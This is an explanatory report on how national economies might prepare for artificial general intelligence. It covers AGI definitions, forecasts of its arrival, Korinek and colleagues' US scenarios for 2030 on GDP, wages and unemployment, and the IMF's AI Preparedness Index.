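# Preparing National Economies for Artificial General Intelligence, and the Case for Planning Together

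## What it means to prepare an economy for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This covers management, professional, sales and office work, but not work that requires physical presence. Preparing an economy for AGI means putting policies, institutions and data in place before it arrives, so that the economy can absorb its effects. A government can do some of this alone, but other parts may require joint planning, in which two or more governments agree in advance on measurements, rules or responses. There is no single agreed agenda for either approach. Economists, think tanks, international organisations and some governments have put forward overlapping ideas, most of which remain proposals.

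The subject reached the centre of the economics profession in July 2026. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and two fellow organisers announced a statement with more than 200 signatories, sixteen of them Nobel laureates. It warns that AI could drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Lichtenberg (2026), a business editor at Fortune, read it as an admission that economists lack the knowledge they need to guide them. Within days the list had nearly 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories' agreement that AI matters did not settle what to do about it.

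### What counts as AGI

The definition above comes from work on the geopolitics of AGI by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The centre concedes that experts dispute the definition and that some reject the concept. Other definitions are more demanding. *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), a talk to the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, requires at least human-level performance on *all* cognitive tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) likewise defines AGI as systems that perform intellectual tasks at or above the human level across domains. The difference between "most" and "all" matters to economists. If AI can do most cognitive work, people can move into the rest, where wages may even rise, but if it can do all of it, they can move only into physical work or jobs where customers insist on a human being.

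Transformative AI is AI that changes growth, work and incomes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. A system that did two-thirds of office tasks very cheaply might transform an economy without being AGI. A system that matched every professional might be AGI but change little for years if it were very expensive to run.

One could object that this is too vague to plan around. A law cannot take effect "when AGI arrives" if two of a government's own ministries disagree about whether it has, and a pact between rival governments would be even harder to put into effect. Scores on AI tests do not obviously help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), an account of a forum held in the US Capitol, treats definitions based on them as poorly suited to policy.

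The usual reply is to swap the word for an economic threshold. A good example comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of specialists and of people with strong forecasting records. For its purposes, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
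- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This threshold is much easier to argue about productively than "human-level intelligence", but the factor of five is a problem for planners. An employer has little reason to replace a worker with a system that costs five times the wage, so the threshold marks what AI can do rather than when jobs start to go. A finance ministry would want a second threshold closer to its own concerns, such as a set fall in office employment or in the share of income going to wages.

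Korinek proposed tracking four kinds of indicator and revising predictions as they change: research breakthroughs (above all, AI that automates AI research), the performance of new products, deployment across the economy, and financial markets. Statistical offices can measure deployment, and market prices are available daily, though Korinek grants that they are noisy. A trade-off seems unavoidable, because research results give early warning but are hard to interpret, while wages and employment are easy to interpret but change late. Thresholds are therefore a reasonably good answer to the charge of vagueness, but someone has to choose between an early signal and a clear one.

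### Three meanings of preparedness

Governments and international bodies use "AI preparedness" to mean at least three different things, and a country can do well at one and badly at another.

Preparing an economy for AGI most commonly means *readiness to adopt today's AI*, and the worry is mostly that countries will miss out on its benefits. In *Gen-AI*, a staff note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cazzaniga (2024) advised poorer countries to build digital infrastructure and skills, and richer ones to update regulation and help workers change jobs.

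*Readiness for security emergencies* covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems. In the spring of 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on such emergencies with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to assess the hardest scenarios immediately because the timelines may be short.

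*Readiness for large economic disruption*, the subject here, concerns what happens to jobs, incomes, public revenue and banks if AI takes over much of the work that people now do for pay. Adoption matters because it determines how fast disruption spreads, and security matters because governments that fear each other share less. A country can be ready in the first sense without being ready in the third. With excellent digital infrastructure and eager firms, it would score well on readiness to adopt, but for the same reason it might face mass job displacement sooner than its neighbours.

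### Why public budgets depend on wages

National income goes to workers as wages and to owners of capital (buildings, machines, software, shares) as profits, rent and interest. The part that goes to workers is called the labour share. Governments rely heavily on it for revenue because wages are easy to tax. Employers report wages and withhold the tax, and few workers move abroad to avoid it, whereas capital income is easier to defer or shift to another country. Social insurance also depends on wages, since payroll contributions fund many pensions and unemployment benefits, and a person's work record often determines what he or she can claim.

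Suppose a country has a national income of 100 and taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. AI then raises that income by 10%, while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 40%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 110 |
| Wages | 60 | 44 |
| Capital income | 40 | 66 |
| Tax on wages (30%) | 18 | 13.2 |
| Tax on capital income (15%) | 6 | 9.9 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 23.1 |

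The country is richer, but its government collects less revenue just as more people need help. If a third of the wage tax pays for pensions and unemployment benefits, funding for them falls from 6 to 4.4, a drop of more than a quarter. To keep revenue at 24% of national income, the government would have to raise the capital tax from 15% to 20%, and owners who can move their capital elsewhere may do so. That risk is one reason people consider joint planning.

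Korinek uses two equations to explain why AI would push the labour share down when earlier machines did not make workers superfluous. In an industrial economy, output is *Y = A F(K, L)*, where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *F* is the rule by which the two combine. Firms can build more capital but not more workers, so labour is the bottleneck, and its pay rises as technology and capital improve. With AGI, the equation becomes *Y = A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* stands for computing power and robots that can do anything a worker can. Labour and machines now add together as a single input, so no employer has reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, and wages fall as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. Output grows faster than before because firms can now build every input.

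The argument is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions. Korinek assumes that robots will be able to do all physical work soon after AGI arrives, and he treats people and machines as perfect substitutes by adding them as *L + M*. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a Bank of England keynote, Korinek (2026) lists several things that would break or delay the substitution: lags in production and diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms and households), knowledge that nobody has written down, laws that reserve tasks for people, and work that customers value because a human does it, in sport, art or religion. He expects the gains to go mainly to capital owners if labour does lose its value, and suggests social insurance that does not depend on having a job. Korinek is at the AI company Anthropic, on leave from the University of Virginia, but gave the talk in a personal capacity.

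### From scenarios to official exercises

A scenario exercise is a structured discussion of what would follow if a described future came about. It yields judgments, not forecasts. Much of the economic work on AGI in this form goes back to Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article in the IMF's magazine that appeared a year after ChatGPT. In slides from October 2024, 

JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), he listed the three futures to which he gave more than a 10% chance each:

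- Business as usual, in which AI raises productivity much as the internet boom did.
- Gradual progress to AGI over about 20 years.
- Rapid progress to AGI within three to five years.

His advice, as the IMF magazine's editor summarised it, was to prepare reforms for all of these and revise them as the future unfolds. This is useful because the same policy can look very different from one future to the next. A two-year retraining course for redundant accountants is sensible under business as usual, and might still pay for itself if AGI is 20 years away. If AGI is four years away, the course may train people for jobs that vanish soon after they graduate.

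Think tanks and official bodies have since taken up the approach. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five scenarios for policymakers to test their plans against, ranging from a new "AI winter" of stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. Canada's 2025 exercise included a central government department, but the topic was security. The IMF has run its own exercise on the economy. A UN expert panel has proposed new international bodies.

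### When AGI might arrive

In December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Forecasters disagree enormously about how far these models are from AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has timelines at the short end of the range. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It also predicts that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI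 progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median year of 2047.

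Neither forecast is a sound basis for a national budget. The short one rests heavily on one report about one company, and the forecasters say they could not work out why their earlier model had failed. Their dates have also shifted. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then reported little change, and the large jump followed in November. Other short forecasts do not necessarily add much evidence. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), for example, suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence but drew on the same METR report.

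The long forecast is weak for a different reason, because the panel answered before that report came out and had already underestimated the pace of progress on a smaller question. Its median guesses for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

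The same panel's answers also show why the date of AGI may be the wrong thing to focus on. Asked how AI will rank among technologies by 2040, the experts on average gave a 35% chance that it will be as important as electricity, a 24% chance that it will be as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be more important still. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity a decade before the panel's median date for AGI.

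### Preparing without an agreed date

The World Economic Forum's advisory *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* is chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan's AI safety institute. Its briefing paper *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*, published in May 2026, argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policymakers should prepare for AGI instead of trying to predict it. They can prepare through scenario planning, evidence-based governance, and no-regrets actions, meaning measures worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. Korinek argued for acting quickly more bluntly in the announcement of the July statement, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

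This seems plainly right for cheap measures. Better statistics on which firms use AI, and for which tasks, would be useful in any of Korinek's three futures. So would a payment system that can get money to every household within a week, which is also useful in recessions.

Expensive measures are different, because they can do harm if AGI arrives late. A government that raises taxes on capital 20 years too soon may discourage investment that would have raised wages in the meantime. Generous payments that aren't linked to work could draw people out of jobs that employers still need to fill. A ministry that raises the alarm in 2027 may lose its credibility and be ignored in 2045.

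A rough calculation shows when the case for preparing depends on the date AGI arrives. Suppose a standing programme costs 1 unit a year and would save 50 units in the year AGI arrives. It pays for itself if the chance of arrival in a given year exceeds 2%. The panel's figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, or about 1.7% a year, so the programme narrowly fails to pay for itself. On the AI Futures Project's figures, the expected savings are many times the cost. If the programme cost only 0.1 units a year, it would pay for itself on both sets of figures. The council's argument therefore works for the cheap programme, but the case for the expensive one depends on which forecast is used.

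Governments can narrow the gap by legislating in advance for measures that take effect only when an economic threshold is crossed, such as a tax change triggered by a fall in labour's share of income. This delays most of the cost until the evidence is in, but it depends on an indicator that moves early enough to be useful. It also doesn't settle how much preparation would save. The saving of 50 used in the calculation was invented, and economists' estimates of AI's effect on output and incomes differ at least as widely as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

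## How large the economic effect could be by 2030

Estimates of AI's effect on output and jobs differ by orders of magnitude, and they are hard to compare because economists have used different models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September through its Anthropic Institute, provides a common model of the US economy through 2030. Sceptics and believers can both enter their views about AI as a handful of numbers and see what growth, wages and unemployment would follow. Korinek and colleagues used it to model three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities. In these scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI.

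### Tasks and bottlenecks

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Firms assign each task to a worker or to capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can automate a task, so that capital does it alone, or augment a worker, who then does it faster. Korinek and colleagues assume that until 2030 AI can automate or augment only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers, and not other work such as building, cleaning or driving. This assumption is much more cautious than the equation in which Korinek added people and machines together across the whole economy.

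How much the work unaffected by AI limits growth depends on how easily one task can replace another. Cheaper contract review, for example, does little for a building site that is short of bricklayers. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, which means that when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses only about 5% more of it relative to the other.

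To see how strong this limit is, suppose two kinds of task each account for half of all spending, and AI improves only one of them. With an elasticity of 0.5, making that half ten times as productive raises total output 2.3-fold. Making it a hundred times as productive raises output 3.3-fold, and making it free raises output fourfold, the maximum. The half that AI doesn't improve becomes a bottleneck, so firms spend a growing share of their money on it and the people who do it earn more.

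The figure of 0.5 comes from earlier work on automation and traces back to one estimate across three broad occupation groups. Other estimates range from below one to above one. If the true value is above one, the bottleneck disappears, because firms can do more of whatever has become cheap. The size of the projected effect therefore depends heavily on a number that economists have not settled.

### What goes into each scenario

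The three scenarios differ in five assumptions about AI. All three start from the estimate that, in mid-2026, AI can affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people use it for 10% of the work on those tasks.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
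| Share of AI's work that is automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A short formula estimates the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). It multiplies the top three rows together, with the row for productivity gain expressed as a logarithm, and then by labour's 60% share of income. The substantial scenario gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The modest scenario gives 0.7% and the extreme one about 14%, slightly more than the 13.4% in the full solution. Each of the three inputs is at most about three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but multiplying them produces a twentyfold difference.

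GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment. In the extreme scenario the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI, and this extra capital contributes more to GDP than the productivity gain does.

Workers whom AI displaces have to look for jobs, mostly outside cognitive work, and two frictions slow them down. Cognitive wages close only half the gap each year to the level at which everybody would keep a job, so firms lay people off in the meantime. Changing occupation is also hard. Of the unemployed Americans who found work in the 2010s, about one in seven crossed between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues infer that an hour spent looking for work in the other group counts for only 17% as much as an hour spent looking in one's own. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, reasoning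 that managers and professionals cross less often than sales and office staff, and that crossing will be even harder when many people are searching at once. They acknowledge that these figures are guesses, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure them.

AI also speeds up research, but not by much before 2030. The research budget is a fixed share of GDP, so a GDP a third larger funds about a third more research. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise be, because a slightly faster growth rate takes decades to make a large difference.

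### The three scenarios in 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
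| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice because the extra output equals about ten months of ordinary growth, spread over four years. In the substantial scenario, growth is faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999), and the labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment still stays within its ordinary range. The extreme scenario has no precedent. For comparison, annual unemployment in the United States peaked at just under 10% after the global financial crisis.

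The split between lower pay and lost jobs is less certain than the table suggests. If cognitive wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42% below their no-AI path and hardly any extra cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, they would be 3% *above* that path, and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Economists don't agree on how fast wages adjust, so a government preparing for the extreme scenario can't tell from the model whether it will mostly need to support the unemployed or top up low pay.

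The supply of capital matters even more. Korinek and colleagues put the capital stock at 3.5 times annual output. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) charts their results, with US GDP without AI at about $33.6 trillion in 2030. An extra 56% of capital would then be worth around $66 trillion, or roughly two years of American output, on top of ordinary investment. It is hard to see who could build that much in under four years. Korinek and colleagues concede that they assume more capital than saving at historical rates would provide. They reply that most of this capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and which takes a year or two to build.

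If capital is only a third as responsive to higher returns as first assumed, the extreme scenario's GDP gain drops from 32% to 21%, and the average wage goes from 10% above its no-AI path to 9% below it. Even this smaller gain requires about $39 trillion of additional capital. So the extreme scenario probably overstates how much output could grow by 2030, and it may greatly overstate how well workers would do.

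### Who receives the gain

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises but the labour share falls, leaving workers as a group with almost exactly the same total income as they would have without AI. The calculation below sets national income without AI at 100.

| | No AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 132.4 | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 45.2% | |
| Total wages | 60 | 59.8 | −0.3% |
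| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 | +81.4% |

The paper's results table has the same 81.4% for capital income but +0.5% for total wages. The wage figure differs slightly because Korinek and colleagues add up the pay of everyone with a job. The average wage is 9.7% higher, but about 8.4% fewer people are working, so total wages rise by only 0.5%. On either method, the country becomes a third richer and total wages hardly change.

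Workers in cognitive occupations lose 31% of their combined pay, and workers in all other occupations gain nearly the same amount. The economy's gain is almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so there would be enough money to compensate them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that compensation would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Much of the income taxed to fund it would belong to owners of capital.

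More capable AI isn't necessarily worse for workers. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a case in which AI is only as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but automates 90% of the work it affects, creates no new human tasks and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, yet total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the GDP gain. Economists call this "so-so" automation, in which a machine is just good enough to replace a person but saves little money. A ministry that watches only for highly capable AI could miss this kind of automation.

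### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults, which the polling company Morning Consult carried out in August 2026. The questions covered when AI will be able to match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also covered how widely people will use AI, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

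The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. The same respondent expects half of that use to be automation, and expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job. Views differ widely on how much time AI saves. About 30% of respondents said it saves no time on a task that suits it, while 49% said it cuts the time at least in half.

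Based on respondents' views, the model gives a median outcome of GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the research, gives slightly higher figures of 10% and around 5%. It also reports that about one in ten respondents holds views in line with the extreme scenario.

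This supports the substantial scenario less strongly than it appears to. Respondents were not asked to forecast GDP or unemployment, and the outcomes come from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When employed people were asked about their own jobs, the median cognitive worker said AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27% of their working hours by 2030, while the list of eight tasks implies 71% of cognitive work. Using 27% instead of 71% would lower the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do to about 17%, below even the modest scenario, and would cut the implied effect on GDP by more than half. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know things about their jobs that a list of eight tasks leaves out.

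### What the model leaves out

Several omissions bear on how a government should read the results:

- Robots. The 34% pay rise for non-cognitive workers depends on there being no machines to compete with them.
- Falls in demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost others theirs, so unemployment could go higher than the model allows.
- Recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI itself.
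- Policy and politics, including new benefits or taxes, opposition to data centres and demands for a pause.
- The cost of starting again. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage immediately, whereas displaced workers have typically taken losses of 10–20% in their next job.

The model also covers only the United States. It provides evidence about how large a disruption one country might face, but almost none about spillovers, the effects of one country's economy or policies on another. The case for joint planning therefore needs separate evidence about spillovers.

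Anthropic published this research, and as a company that sells AI, it has an interest in people believing that AI will be powerful. That interest could have influenced the estimate of how many tasks AI can affect today, which comes from records of how people use Anthropic's model, Claude. However, Korinek and colleagues start from productivity gains of 35–57% on a task, in line with field trials, rather than the roughly fivefold gain estimated from conversations with Claude.

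Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, who is known for low estimates of AI's economic effect. Anthropic lists their unresolved criticisms. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all.

### Why other estimates are lower or higher

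The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's own estimate, and studies for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, give figures of the same order of magnitude. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk by a critic of Acemoglu's estimate, puts it at an extra 0.07% of productivity growth a year, which would add about 0.7% over a decade.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work, the same formula that produces 14% for the extreme scenario. His estimate is lower because his inputs are smaller. If people use AI for 4% of the economy's work and do that work a third more efficiently, the total gain is small. For a large gain, AI would have to spread much further or do much more on each task. In 2023, banks and consultants forecast around 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which assumes something closer to the substantial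 scenario.

The high-end estimates depend mainly on how AI is assumed to affect research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model an explosive acceleration in which AI automates research and the discoveries make the AI better at research. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues leave out this loop. In those scenarios, discoveries make people more productive but do not automate anything further, so Korinek and colleagues describe their research effect as probably a lower bound.

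Their own equation shows what an explosion would require. The growth rate of ideas is

*g = νR / A^2.86*

where *R* is the resources going into research, *A* is the stock of ideas and *ν* is a constant. Ideas get harder to find: when the stock grows by 1%, keeping up the same pace takes about 2.86% more research. In the scenarios *R* rises only in line with GDP, which isn't nearly enough to cause an acceleration. But suppose that AI does the research and improves with each discovery. If a 1% larger stock of ideas raised effective research by more than 2.86%, growth would speed up with every round. If it raised it by less, the boost would fade.

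Real research may or may not pass this test. AI systems doing research can copy themselves and work around the clock, and METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic is some evidence for the loop. The main reason for doubt is the bottleneck argument. Drug trials and the construction of chip factories take years, and making thinking free wouldn't shorten either. Software research has fewer physical steps, so an acceleration could plausibly start there and take much longer to show up in GDP.

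Very long-run theories can predict less dramatic growth. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In his model, computing power eventually automates every task that is essential for growth, and people keep some of the inessential ones. Output then grows in line with computing power, so how quickly firms can build chips, power stations and data centres limits growth. The extreme scenario would face an early form of this limit, because it requires $66 trillion of extra capital.

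### When AI agents can run a firm

Google DeepMind researchers Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence*, an October essay for the DeepMind Institute, that counting tasks misses what matters most. They think the economy will change when AI agents get good at working together, and that skill at individual tasks is not enough. Firms compete with firms, so an AI that beats most individuals may still lose to a well-run group of people.

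*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the formal version, illustrates this with an invented workforce of fourteen. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are very good at helping others work together. A product needs both skills, and the weaker one limits the result, so a coder or writer working alone has an overall competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI scoring 3 at everything would therefore outscore every person tested alone but still be less competent than the team.

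Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. Dividing up the work makes a growing firm more productive, until meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting interests cost more than an extra worker adds. In the example, the best size for a firm is

*1.75 / (1 − c) − 1*

where *c* measures how well its members coordinate. At the specialists' level of 0.75, the best size is six people. At 0.9 it is about sixteen, at 0.99 it is 174, and at 1 there is no limit, since a larger firm is always more productive than a smaller one. AI that crossed this threshold could suddenly replace many small firms with a few giant ones.

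There are good reasons to think AI could coordinate better than people do. Copies of a model can share their complete working state and have no careers to protect. But the evidence Imas and colleagues collect is mostly discouraging so far. In tests from 2025, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents made step-by-step planning 39–70% worse. Newer models may do much better, but OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents on mathematical problems still report that the agents tend to end up working separately.

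The formula is illustrative, and Imas and colleagues admit that it is somewhat ad hoc. Their explanation for why the economy has changed little despite impressive AI is still plausible, and it implies that change could be sudden. It also suggests wages as a warning sign, since Imas expects AI to affect them before employment or market structure. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, however, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% while cognitive wages are only 0.3% below their no-AI path. A statistical office that tracked only wages or only employment could therefore miss the start of the change.

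### What the data show so far

Businesses have steadily adopted AI, but most adopters use it only lightly. In late 2025, 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI, according to the Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues use as a starting point. By December 2026 the share of firms had risen to about a quarter, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one task in a hundred.

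The clearest effect on GDP comes from building AI rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centre construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. Much of the money goes on imports, which limits the gain. The three scenarios cover what AI does once it is running and leave out the extra demand from construction, so these estimates don't show that any of the scenarios has begun. Furman thinks the evidence for productivity gains is debatable and that any gains so far have not been large.

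Effects on jobs have also been small, although some studies find lower starting wages in exposed occupations. Imas and colleagues see leaner start-ups, flatter hierarchies and steady or rising demand for experienced managers. Brown reports that labour's share of US income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, well below the 60% that Korinek and colleagues start from. This looks more alarming, but statistical agencies measure the labour share in several ways, and the decline began long before modern AI. A finance ministry should therefore pay more attention to how far the share falls in each scenario than to the level it reaches.

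The lack of a visible effect in economic data so far is only weak evidence against the extreme scenario. With the estimates for mid-2026, the productivity formula gives a total gain of about 0.3%, far too small to stand out in national statistics. All three scenarios start from the same point and diverge almost entirely after 2027. If the adoption curves are projected forward, AI would be doing about 2%, 4% or 7% of the economy's work at the start of 2028, depending on the scenario, up from 1.4% in mid-2026. Good surveys could detect these differences. Korinek told Brown that it should become clear over the next year or two how fast AI is improving and spreading.

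### Whether organisations set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but the economy to change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative but argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They also point to a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as proofs, and on open-ended tasks, such as reorganising a company, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was wise.

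The history of technology largely supports their view, and so does the gap between what AI can do in 2026 and how little of the economy's work it does. But slow adoption would not necessarily keep the effect small. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only 20% of the work it could do, as in the modest one, the formula would still give a productivity gain of nearly 5% by 2030, more than in the substantial scenario. Adoption would presumably continue after 2030.

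Another reply is that existing organisations don't have to change if new ones can replace them. In the model of Imas and colleagues, employment changes gradually when AI displaces people within firms that use both, but it can change suddenly when firms made up of AI agents outcompete firms made up of people. For example, an insurer that needs ten years to redesign its claims department might lose its customers within three years to a new rival built without one.

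The disagreement is thus partly about how easily AI-run firms could enter a market. In software or online retail, little would stop them once AI agents could coordinate. A new hospital, bank or law firm needs licences, accountable people and the trust of its customers, however good its AI is. Governments set many of these requirements, so they have some control over the pace of change in those sectors, but much less in sectors like software and online retail, where change would probably begin.

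## Which countries would gain and which would fall behind

The scenarios for 2030 cover only the United States. *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, models the whole world economy. It finds that AI raises output everywhere over ten years, but by about twice as much in the United States as in low-income countries, so poor countries fall behind only in relative terms. This may not hold with AGI, because the model has no unemployment and even its optimistic case assumes a much smaller productivity gain than Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

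### How the AI Preparedness Index works

Part of the difference between countries comes from their scores on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, described in Cazzaniga's 2024 staff note. The index covers 174 countries and has four components: digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, human capital and labour market policies, and regulation and ethics. IMF staff take official data and perception surveys from eight organisations, including the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum. They put every indicator on a common scale, average the indicators within each component, and average the four components. Scores run from 0 to 1, so each component contributes at most 0.25.

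These scores come from the 2024 edition. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up exactly.

| | Digital infrastructure | Innovation and integration | Human capital and labour policy | Regulation and ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Malaysia | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
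| Philippines | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| India | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Nigeria | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

China and Malaysia have almost the same total, but China has better digital infrastructure, while Malaysia does better on skills, labour policy and regulation. A simple average hides this difference. It also counts strength in one area as making up for weakness in another, which is doubtful near the bottom of the table. For example, an excellent data protection law does little for a firm in Lagos that can't get a reliable internet connection.

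### From a score to a GDP effect

In the model, three things determine how much a country's productivity rises:

- *Exposure* is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do, meaning jobs above the median on an index of such overlap. It reaches 60% in advanced economies, compared with 42% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income ones.
- *Preparedness* is the index score.
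- *Access* is the availability of chips, data centres and data. It equals 1 if nothing restricts it and 0.5 if a country faces serious limits.

With the United States as the reference, the formula is

*productivity gain = US gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (US exposure × US preparedness) × access*

In work that serves only the home market, such as teaching, nursing and shopkeeping, exposure to AI is 0.47 in low-income countries and 0.67 in the United States. Preparedness is 0.35 in low-income countries and 0.77 in the United States. Dividing each low-income figure by the US one and multiplying the two ratios gives 0.32, so AI raises productivity in this sector by about a third as much in a low-income country as in the United States. If the low-income country reached the US level of preparedness, its gain would still be only 70% as large, because a smaller share of its workers do the kind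 of work that AI helps with.

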